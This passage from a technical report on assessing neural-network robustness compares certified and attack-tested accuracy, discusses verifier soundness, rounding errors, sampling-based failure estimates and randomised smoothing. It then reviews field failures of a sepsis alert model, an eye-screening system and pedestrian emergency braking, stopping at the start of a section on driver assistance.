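On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the best attack-tested network has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at the limit of 8/255. Networks with proofs score far lower. One competition problem set contains recent networks whose training was meant to make proofs easier. Its proposer ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture:

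| Network | Limit | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

The last column adds the undecided pictures to the certified ones, because the verifier might have certified all of them with more time. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy is 38 points below the best attack-tested accuracy. The certified network may be about as robust as the network with the best attack-tested accuracy but hard to verify, or it may be less robust.

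The second explanation accounts for nearly all of the gap. Undecided pictures contribute at most 1.34 points. On the other uncertified pictures, the verifier found an actual failure or the network had already misclassified the original. The certified network is therefore weak under attack as well, and its true robust accuracy is at most 36.83%.

Training causes this. Developers of such networks add a penalty based on interval arithmetic, so that the network learns weights that keep the calculated ranges narrow. This rules out networks like the small one above, which computes 0.3 − 2*x*₂ through steps in which *x*₁ cancels out, so interval arithmetic gives too wide a range. A network that computes 0.3 − 2*x*₂ directly gives the same outputs and is easy to verify. But on photographs, avoiding such cancellations seems to restrict what a network can learn, and its ordinary accuracy drops to 57%.

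The leading attack-tested network was not trained to keep its ranges narrow, so a verifier would probably return "unknown" for most pictures. Its robust accuracy of 73.71% is only an upper bound, but a new attack would have to lower it by about 37 points to reach the certified network's level. This seems unlikely, since later attacks on similarly trained networks have changed the figures very little. A certifier who accepted only proofs would therefore prefer a network that is probably half as robust and misclassifies 43% of ordinary pictures instead of 6%.

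The gap can be small on handwritten digits, an easier task, where the two figures for the network mentioned in the previous section are less than a point apart. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the narrower one, but its true robust accuracy could be higher, because so many of its pictures are undecided. Resolving this would take a lot of computing. The verifier spent the full 1,000 seconds on each of 1,433 pictures, or more than 16 days for one network if the checks run one after another. Randomised smoothing, a sampling method explained in the next section, can certify larger networks, but only at a stated confidence.

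### Small regions and changes that are hard to describe

Most proofs hold only around one test input, so a certified accuracy such as 66.04% is an estimate from a sample. Like any test score, it may not apply to the customer's photographs if they differ from the test set.

A verifier can also prove properties of the whole input space, or of large parts of it, as in the ACAS Xu study. One group of 12 checks in the 2026 competition covers control systems with two to six inputs, and the requirement has to hold everywhere in the permitted range. Three verifiers decided all 12. These networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 weights, though, and a network that processes photographs has thousands of inputs. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove that no two similar inputs anywhere could give very different outputs. This requires two copies of the network in one calculation, and they succeeded only on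 small networks. For image systems, a provider could instead run a verifier on each new input during use and send undecided ones to a person, but this can take up to 1,000 seconds per picture, so it suits only decisions that can wait.

Rain and glare are also hard to write as formulas. A raindrop on a lens, like a sticker on a road sign, changes some pixels greatly and leaves others unchanged. An L-infinity limit large enough to include every rainy picture would also include pictures that show nothing recognisable, so the proof would fail.

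Researchers have tried three ways round this:

- **Physical models.** In the MetaRoom problems, a program calculates how an indoor scene changes as the camera moves. Six verifiers proved at least 92 of 100 such checks in 2026. However, typical movements were a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, far less than a robot's camera moves in practice.
- **Generative networks.** A second network learns to produce the change, and the verifier treats the two networks as one. For slanted handwritten digits, six verifiers decided all 72 checks, with 64 proofs. Other researchers used a generator to describe camera views from a taxiing aircraft by four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for the surroundings.
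- **Boxes around rewordings.** For text, researchers rewrite a sentence in many ways, turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, and draw the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier then checks every point in the box.

Each method depends on an accurate description of the change. A proof about generated rain covers only the rain that the generator can produce. In the street-scene tests described earlier, simulated fog was a poor guide to performance in real fog, and a generator that produces unrealistic fog would give a proof the same fault. A certifier would have to compare the generator's images with real ones before relying on the proof.

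The verifier refuted 662 of the 1,080 sentence checks, but the points that broke the requirement may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. A text box may also leave out real rewordings, so a proof over the box may not cover them. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the larger language model that turns sentences into numbers.

These methods suit sensor readings better than pictures or text. The aircraft-parts networks in the table came from Collins Aerospace and take measurements such as a component's condition over time. An engineer can state that up to 16 of these readings may be wrong by up to 40%, or that the predicted life should change in one direction as wear increases. Eight verifiers proved all 45 of the true requirements in this group.

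### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds the result of every calculation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this difference can make a proof false. They used networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, and a verifier that is complete in theory. They darkened a test picture until the verifier could only just prove that its label was stable, then found the picture in the permitted region that came closest to changing the label. Finally, they added random changes of less than a millionth of the colour range until rounding made the network give a wrong answer that the proof had ruled out.

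Which picture breaks the guarantee depends on the software and hardware, because different programs for the same network round differently. Kaulen and colleagues saw the same problem in the 2025 competition, where some counterexamples violated a requirement on one machine but not on another. Jia and Rinard needed darkened pictures to produce failures, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports failures within the certified limit for unaltered test pictures.

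Accidental rounding errors pose little practical risk. In the first example above, *y* never falls below 0.1, so an error of a millionth can't matter. Only results very close to the boundary are at risk, and ordinary noise is unlikely to produce the exact combination needed to change them. Deliberate abuse is more worrying. Jia and Rinard also built networks whose design and weights made an incomplete verifier return wrong results. A provider that wanted a certificate could do the same, so a certifier can't assume that rounding errors are random.

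Requiring a margin, for example that *y* stays above 0.001 instead of 0, is sound only if somebody has proved that the total rounding error is smaller than the margin. Jia and Rinard warn that adjusting a tolerance by guesswork won't solve the problem. Verifiers can instead round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the true result always lies in between. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, handles rounding soundly on ordinary processors, according to its developers. A quantised network avoids this kind of error by calculating in whole numbers. In either case, the proof has to model the arithmetic of the delivered product.

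### Faulty verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs that can contain mistakes, and these are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to most difficult checks. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains 26 networks trained to give wrong answers at chosen points, 206 in all, and right, stable answers nearly everywhere else, so that ordinary attacks don't find the planted failures. A verifier that returns "proved" for a region with a planted failure must have a fault. The tests exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers, including alpha-beta-CROWN.

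The 2026 competition included 60 checks of this kind. Alpha-beta-CROWN answered 59 correctly and received one penalty, its only one in the main track. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, received 8 penalties on these checks and 94 in total. Penalties cover both invalid counterexamples and false proofs, but only false proofs would put an unsafe product on the market.

The competition can miss false proofs because its organisers reject a proof only if another program finds a valid counterexample. On the 200 transformer checks, a verifier called ACT reported a proof every time and received full marks, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123. The proposers of these checks had already removed the cases where an attack succeeded, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may have found a better method for transformers. But it received 10 penalties on other problems and proved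 only 35 of the photograph checks on which alpha-beta-CROWN proved 127, so a certifier should not rely on its 200 proofs without further evidence.

A certifier can reduce the risk by running two verifiers and accepting only proofs on which they agree. Agreement is weaker evidence if the verifiers share code, as SuperSimple and alpha-beta-CROWN do, or use the same mathematical method. New verifiers are becoming easier to write. A small team built Vibecheck, which took second place with no penalties in the main track, by using the coding assistant Claude Code for two months.

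A stronger safeguard is to have the verifier write its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check, so the certifier has to trust only the checker. Researchers have built verifiers that do this, and Ladner and colleagues name it as a long-term goal for the competition. Until that goal is met, a certifier should ask for the verifier's name and version, its results on problems with planted failures, the time limit, and the number of undecided cases.

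## Estimating the probability of failure from samples

Sampling gives a third kind of evidence, between attack and proof. The evaluator draws random perturbations from a stated distribution, runs the network on each one and counts the failures. This gives an estimate of the failure probability, the chance that a perturbation drawn from that distribution makes the system fail. The distribution might be noise that shifts every colour value by a random amount of up to 8/255. The evaluator only has to run the network, so the method works on networks that are far too large to verify.

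Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argued that worst-case definitions of robustness are too strong for practical networks to satisfy, and proposed requiring correct behaviour with a stated probability instead. Engineers already treat jet engines this way. Levy and Katz (2021) note in *RoMA* that engines occasionally fail, and that manufacturers use the mean time between failures to argue that the engine system as a whole is safe. The draft of Part 3 includes estimates of failure probability in its reliability family, though ISO concedes that they are "not sound", meaning that a network can pass even though failures exist.

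### How many samples a claim needs

If a network fails on a share *p* of perturbations, the chance that it handles *n* independent ones without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The evaluator wants this chance to be no more than a small number *α*, such as 5%. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the zero-failure rule:

*n* = ln(*α*) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Failure probability to rule out | Samples without a failure, 95% confidence | Samples without a failure, 99% confidence |
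|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About 4.6 million |

Raising the confidence level takes few extra samples, but showing that the failure probability is ten times lower takes ten times as many. A 95% confidence level means that a network whose failure probability is exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in 20, not that a network that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the limit.

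If the network fails *k* times in *n* samples, the evaluator can use the Clopper-Pearson limit, which two statisticians published in 1934. It is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly *α*:

Σ C(*n*,*i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = *α*, summing from *i* = 0 to *k*

With *k* = 0 this is the zero-failure rule again. To show at 95% confidence that *p* is below 1%, a network needs 299 samples with no failures, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two. The larger tests are less likely to reject a good network. A network that fails on 0.1% of perturbations, a tenth of the limit, has about a 26% chance of failing the 299-sample test but about a 3% chance of failing the 628-sample test.

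The evaluator has to choose the number of samples and the number of failures allowed before testing. Suppose a provider sees one failure in 299 samples, draws 174 more without a failure and reports one in 473. If providers may do this, a network that fails on exactly 1% of perturbations passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions raise this rate. ISO's clause on reliability estimates does not require a confidence limit or a minimum number of samples. A provider could draw 100 perturbations, see no failures and report an estimate of zero, but a network that fails on 3% of perturbations has almost a 5% chance of showing no failures in 100 samples.

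### Copies of one picture are not separate samples

Adding noise to a picture is much easier than collecting and labelling a new one, so evaluators usually make many noisy copies of a few test pictures. Suppose they make 1,000 copies of each of 100 pictures and the network classifies all of them correctly. If these were 100,000 independent samples, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability would be 0.003%.

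But copies of one picture share the same object, lighting and camera, so a network that handles one copy correctly will probably handle the others correctly too. The 0.003% figure therefore applies only to noise around those 100 pictures. For the customer's pictures, the sample size is 100, and the test can't rule out that the network is unstable around 3% of them. Testing one perturbation of each of 100,000 different pictures would support the 0.003% figure, if the pictures came from the intended domain. A report should therefore give the number of original inputs as well as the number of samples.

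### Simulating rare failures

To rule out a failure probability of one in a billion by counting, an evaluator needs 3 billion samples. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used multi-level splitting, which physicists developed around 1950 to study particles that rarely get through a barrier. It breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones. Each perturbed input gets a score, the network's output for the strongest wrong label minus its output for the right one, so a score of zero or more is a failure. The simulation then runs as follows:

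1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations and score them.
2. Keep the 10% that are closest to failure. The lowest score among them becomes the level.
3. Copy these until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, cancelling any step that takes its score below the level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches zero.

Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.1. If the simulation needs six rounds and 30% of the final samples are failures, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million.

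Webb and colleagues tested this simulation on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A verifier had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of the network could be violated and the other 328 could not. The simulation found violations of exactly those 172. Plain sampling, with 10 billion samples per property, missed the 8 rarest violations and took about 3 minutes per property, compared with about 3 seconds for the simulation. On an image network with 2 million weights, the simulation agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to count.

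Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned the idea into a pass-or-fail test. Their simulation can use as few as two samples. It repeatedly discards the sample further from failure and replaces it with a new one that must be closer to failure than the one discarded. Each replacement multiplies the remaining probability by about 0.6. Reaching a limit of 10⁻³⁰ takes 138 replacements on average. The test requires 167 without a failure, so that a network at the limit has a 1% chance of passing. With 40 runs of the network per replacement, the test takes fewer than 7,000 runs, whereas plain counting would take more than 10³⁰.

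They also tested ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet pictures that it classifies correctly, with a limit of 10⁻¹⁵. It passed on 81 pictures when the noise could change each colour value by up to 2% of its range, and on 59 with changes of up to 6%. The test took about 1,200 to 1,500 runs per picture on average.

These savings depend on an assumption that plain counting doesn't need. The 1% is exact only if each new sample is independent of the one it was copied from, which would take infinitely many small steps. The approximation sometimes fails. In 225 checks of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of 10⁻⁵⁰, the simulation passed 118, but a complete verifier had rejected 9 of those. Tit and colleagues say the limit was too high, which is hard to believe because a region with 10⁻⁵⁰ of the volume in five dimensions would typically measure a ten-billionth of each input's range. It seems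 at least as likely that the two samples moved towards a part of the space where the score rises but never reaches zero. Ten runs gave the same decisions, so repeating the simulation would not have exposed the problem.

A gradient attack might have found some of these failures, so a certifier who accepts a simulated estimate should also ask for such an attack. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset) later used gradients within the simulation, which requires more access to the network.

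### Extrapolating from a bell curve

Levy and Katz's RoMA method needs fewer samples because it assumes how the results are distributed. For each picture, it runs the network on 1,000 noisy copies and records the highest score that any wrong label receives on each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, their mean and standard deviation are enough to calculate how often a wrong label would score above 60%, which Levy and Katz count as a confident mistake. In their example, the mean is 0.499 and the standard deviation is 0.059, so 60% is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the network would make a confident mistake on roughly 4% of copies.

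Before using the curve, RoMA applies a standard statistical test of whether the scores fit it. Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures passed at first. For the others, RoMA rescales the scores with a formula and tests again. It gives no result for pictures that fail the second test, which were about 10% of pictures.

The results differ widely between classes. For VGG16, an older image network, the estimated failure probability was 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks. Levy and Katz sensibly suggest that a buyer of a traffic-sign reader could set a stricter limit for stop signs than for parking signs. However, the averages seem to leave out the pictures without a result, which may be the less stable ones.

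The larger problem is that the statistical test can't check the far tail of the curve. Among 1,000 samples, the most extreme is usually a little over 3 standard deviations from the mean, but a failure probability of one in a billion depends on the curve's shape 6 standard deviations away, where there are no data.

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extended RoMA from single pictures to whole classes by averaging the scores of 100 pictures per class. The method was tested on CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet of about 800,000 weights. The estimated failure probability ranged from 0.09% for airplanes to 0.48% for cats and ships, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Because that margin is at least ten times the estimates, the study can only support a claim that the failure probability for cats is at most about 5.5%.

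Even the 5-point margin is doubtful. The researchers calculated the risk of exceeding it with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value when every result lies within a known range. They took the range from the spread of their own scores. The only certain range is 0 to 1, and with that range the inequality gives no useful bound for 100 pictures at this margin. They also filled the airplane class with pictures of one model, the Airbus A320-200, which appears in the training data, and the score was high, as they expected. They disclosed this, but a provider could pick easy pictures without saying so.

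*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes basing certificates under the AI Act on RoMA and gRoMA. A public authority would set the perturbations and the highest acceptable failure probability, and the developer would then run the test. This separation is a good idea whichever statistical method a certifier uses, because it prevents developers from choosing their own threshold.

The paper's statistics are weaker. Its example is an emergency braking system that may fail at most once in a billion hours, but it reports no measurements. According to the paper, developers can calculate the number of samples in advance from Hoeffding's inequality. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take more than 70,000 years at a million pictures a second. The zero-failure rule, which applies when no sample fails, requires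 4.6 billion.

*Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) compares RoMA with exact counts on small networks, where the two differed by less than one percentage point. An error of that size is acceptable for a failure probability of 5% but too large for checking a limit of 0.01%. On a collision-avoidance network, RoMA gave a score of 97.21%, but the exact method ran out of time after 24 hours, so the score could not be checked against an exact result.

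For language models, scores under random typing errors often don't fit a bell curve even after rescaling. In one comparison, RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 points of the truth, but about 6% of the altered sentences failed, which is common enough to count directly. When the curve doesn't fit, Levy and Perl suggest switching to a related kind of perturbation where it does, such as small changes to the numbers that represent a word. That wouldn't measure how well a model handles typing errors, which still matter in uses such as reading job applications.

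### Randomised smoothing

Random samples can also support a guarantee against attack if the provider changes the product. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) replaces an ordinary network's answer with a vote. The system makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, where the full colour range is 1. An attacker's small change can't move the vote much because the noise is far larger than the change.

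To certify one picture, the evaluator follows three steps:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies to see which label leads.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies, count the votes for that label, and calculate a lower Clopper-Pearson limit *p*ₐ on its true share.
3. If *p*ₐ is above one half, certify the label within the radius *R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*ₐ). Otherwise, give no answer.

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96. No change with an L2 size below *R* can alter the winner of the vote, whatever the attacker knows. Cohen and colleagues used *α* = 0.001, so there is at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large.

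Suppose all 100,000 copies get the same label and *σ* is 0.5. Then *p*ₐ = 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993, Φ⁻¹(*p*ₐ) is about 3.81, and the radius is about 1.9. If only 80% of the copies get that label, the radius drops to about 0.41. More samples help little, since a million copies with the same label would raise the radius only to about 2.2.

On CIFAR-10 pictures, a radius of 1.9 covers every change within the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255, because changing all 3,072 values by 8 steps has an L2 size of 1.74. ImageNet pictures have about 150,000 values, so the limit of 4/255 corresponds to an L2 size of about 6.1. That is twice the largest radius in the ImageNet results, which Cohen and colleagues obtained with a ResNet-50:

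| Radius | Noise *σ* | Ordinary accuracy of the vote | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A standard ResNet-50 is about 76% accurate, so the guarantee lowers accuracy by 9 points at the lowest noise level and 32 at the highest. These figures are from 2019, and current networks may well lose less because they handle noise better. At that time, smoothing was the only certified method that anyone had shown to work on full-size ImageNet pictures.

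The guarantee covers only the vote, so a certifier has to check that the delivered product really votes. A provider who shipped the plain network to save computing time would have no guarantee. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. In daily use, 100 copies are enough for a prediction, which took 0.15 seconds per picture, but the system then declined to answer on 12% of pictures. With 10,000 copies it declined on 1%. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can't change the winner, but can make the vote so close that the system often declines. If the product hands unclear cases to people, this could overload them.

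### Random noise and deliberate attack

Without smoothing, a low failure probability gives almost no protection against an attacker. Consider a simple classifier that adds up all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, some with a plus sign and some with a minus, and changes its label if the total moves by 2,458 steps. An attacker who knows the signs needs to change each value by only 0.8 steps, a tenth of the usual limit of 8. Random noise of up to 8 steps per value mostly cancels out, typically moving the total by about 256 steps. Changing the label requires a move 9.6 times as large, which happens less than once in 10²¹ draws. Any competent attack would therefore defeat this classifier, even though it would pass the limit of 10⁻¹⁵ that Tit and colleagues used on ImageNet.

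Trained networks show the same gap. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 networks under random noise and under attack. The table shows three versions of the ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. The noise column covers only pictures that the network labels correctly without noise. It gives the average share of their noisy copies that keep the right label, with noise of up to 0.03 (about 8/255).

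| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Right under random noise | Right under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.00% |
| On noisy pictures | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.00% |
| On attacked pictures | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves resistance to noise "for free", and suggest cautiously that developers may not need separate methods for noise. However, the noise column leaves out pictures that a network gets wrong even without noise. Multiplying it by ordinary accuracy gives roughly the share of all pictures that a network labels correctly under noise. This is 93% for the network trained on noisy pictures and 84% for the one trained on attacked pictures. The second network does better only when the noise is much stronger than in training. At a noise level of 0.12, it labels about 80% of pictures correctly, compared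 with about 66% for the first. For a product that meets mild sensor noise and no attackers, adversarial training would therefore lead to about two and a half times as many errors as training on noisy pictures.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls worst-case training overly conservative and proposes a middle course that tolerates errors on a small share of perturbations. Webb and colleagues favour estimating the probability of failure, but accept that it is the wrong measure where there is an effective adversary. The choice of measure depends on the threat model. A failure probability suits a camera with an ageing sensor, while an identity check that accepts files from strangers needs attack tests or a worst-case guarantee.

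Even without an attacker, the result depends on the distribution of the noise. Zhang and colleagues also tested the ordinary network in the table with three noise distributions, each with a limit of 0.12. The network kept the right label on 47% of the noisy copies under uniform noise, in which every value up to the limit is equally likely, but on only 31% under Gaussian (bell-curve) noise and 30% under Laplace noise. With a limit of 0.03, the three results were within 2 percentage points of one another.

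Taking more samples narrows the margin of error around the estimated probability of failure, but it does not correct a badly chosen distribution. A provider who knows the product's sensors could measure their noise and draw samples from those measurements. Without such data, the evaluator could test several plausible distributions and apply the threshold to the worst result, which would stop a provider from choosing the most favorable distribution.

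## How tested systems have fared in use

Evaluators choose the conditions in which a product is tested before sale, but not those in which hospitals and drivers later use it. A system that did well in its tests can fail in use because the tests left out a condition, the test data were unlike the data in the field, or the people using it changed the result. Most such failures have more than one of these causes.

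### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose records software is in more than half of US hospitals, offers a program that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. The first version is a logistic regression, a fairly simple formula applied to the patient's record. It isn't a neural network, but the same testing mistakes could affect one. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

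Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the sepsis program on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The program raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). About one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. The program flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

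The two figures measure different things, so the new hospital may not be the only reason they differ. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

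Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much a program's score depends on which predictions are counted. They scored the same program three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time leaving out more of its later predictions.

| Predictions that count | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
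|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient leaves | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Those before the patient meets the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Those before doctors order any treatment or test for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. Since 4.9% of stays involved sepsis, an alert that is right 5% of the time gives a doctor almost no information. The program counts antibiotics as a sign of risk, so its score can rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis, which researchers call label leakage. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Part of the drop is probably unavoidable, because a patient's record contains less information early in a stay.

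Epic could have found the problem before release by discarding every prediction that came after a doctor's first order. Noise tests, adversarial attacks and robustness proofs would not have revealed it, because they all concern changes to the inputs, and the fault was in *M*, the measure of performance. A certifier who repeated Epic's calculation with Epic's definition would presumably have confirmed the published figures.

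The program's performance also depended on the hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65. Nine of the sites came from one study, and their AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. The program did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with cancer or several illnesses (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). A test on data from several outside hospitals, like those in *WILDS*, would have shown this.

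In 2022 Epic replaced the formula with a set of decision trees that each hospital can tune on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the new model on 227,091 visits at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, while the old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. Careful local tuning can therefore close much of the gap, and a developer's reported figures can match performance in use.

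A certifier would still care that the score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, because one alert threshold for every hospital would have worked badly. Epic also advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The AUC of 0.82 there excludes them, which a buyer who saw only that figure would not know.

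The measured performance of an alert system also depends on whether an evaluator counts hospital stays or individual predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the new version of the model had an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once and 0.62 when each prediction counted separately. Counted by prediction, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. The per-prediction results are closer to what nurses experience when they receive repeated alerts about the same patient.

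### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retina specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take up to 10 weeks to reply. Google had a neural network with a CE mark that could answer in less than 10 minutes and was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory.

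Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses using the system in 11 clinics. Google had trained the network on high-quality images and designed it to reject any photograph below a set quality. The nurses had to photograph dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing the pictures.

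Slow connections caused further delays because the system ran on remote computers. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in the first two hours.

The main problem was the rejected photographs rather than the diagnoses. In a separate trial in Thailand's screening programme, the system was about as accurate as the regional specialists. Rejecting a doubtful image is a sensible fail-safe, and Google had clearly expected some poor photographs, because it built a filter for them. But it seems to have underestimated how many there would be and how much a rejection would burden the patient.

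A test on darkened and blurred photographs would have revealed the rejections if the evaluator had counted them. Accuracy measured only on the accepted images would have looked good, and the filter would have passed a test that checked only whether it recognised bad images. Wei and colleagues measured the share of images that a network still accepts under changed conditions, which fits this case much better. To check the threshold, the evaluator would have needed photographs from ordinary clinics rather than from a research hospital.

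The slow uploads came from the building and the network connection, so no test on images would have revealed them. Only a trial in working clinics, or at least an honest description of those clinics, would have identified the problem. MIT Technology Review noted that approval rules in the US and Europe focused mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require better outcomes for patients. Google responded by working with local staff on new procedures, such as letting nurses use their own judgement in borderline cases.

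Some failures are much easier to find in advance. Researchers ran seven screening programs for diabetic eye disease, made by five companies, on recorded images from nearly 24,000 US veterans. The programs did not perform as well as the companies claimed, according to the University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently*. Such a test needs no clinic visits and puts no patient at risk, so an assessor could repeat it before a product goes on sale if somebody keeps a set of images the companies haven't seen.

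### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when the car detects a likely collision. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found that versions designed to detect pedestrians reduce pedestrian crashes by an average of 27%. On unlit roads at night, however, its crash data showed no difference between cars with and without the system, RevZilla reports.

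In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 cars, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, towards a pedestrian dummy on a test track at night. The dummy wore black, white, black with reflective strips, or black trousers with a highly reflective jacket. They also varied the road lighting and the headlight beams.

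The Subaru stopped before reaching the dummy in every run except one, in which the dummy wore reflective strips on a weakly lit road. In that run, the car still slowed by more than 80%. The Honda and the Mazda hit the dummy repeatedly. When the dummy wore black on an unlit road, both cars slowed substantially with high beams on. With low beams, one did not slow at all and the other lost less than a third of its speed, according to Safety+Health. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) concludes that clothes that make people stand out to drivers may make them invisible to the braking system.

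When the dummy wore white, the Mazda slowed less as the road lighting increased, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025). A carmaker therefore can't assume from a test on the darkest road that the car will do better on brighter ones. The same problem arose in the image-damage tests by Saxena and colleagues.

The likely cause here is a condition that the tests left out. Standard sets of corrupted images include fog and noise but nothing like a bright strip on a dark sleeve. A proof of robustness to small pixel changes would not cover such a strip, just as it does not cover a sticker on a stop sign. The sticker attack is the closest of the earlier tests, but it is a deliberate attempt to fool the system, and wearing a safety vest is not. The simplest way to catch the problem is to change only the clothing, as the IIHS did.

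Reflective clothing belongs in the intended domain of a braking system, since road workers wear it at night so that drivers will see them. Outsiders can't tell whether Honda and Mazda left it off their lists or tested it and accepted the result. The study covers only three models, but it shows that cars of the same year can perform very differently in a condition that all of them will meet. Because the researchers tested whole cars, it does not show whether a sensor, a network or the braking logic was at fault.

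### Driver assistance in glare and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it. It relies on cameras alone. A separate function, which Tesla calls degradation detection, is meant to warn the driver when the cameras have poor visibility.

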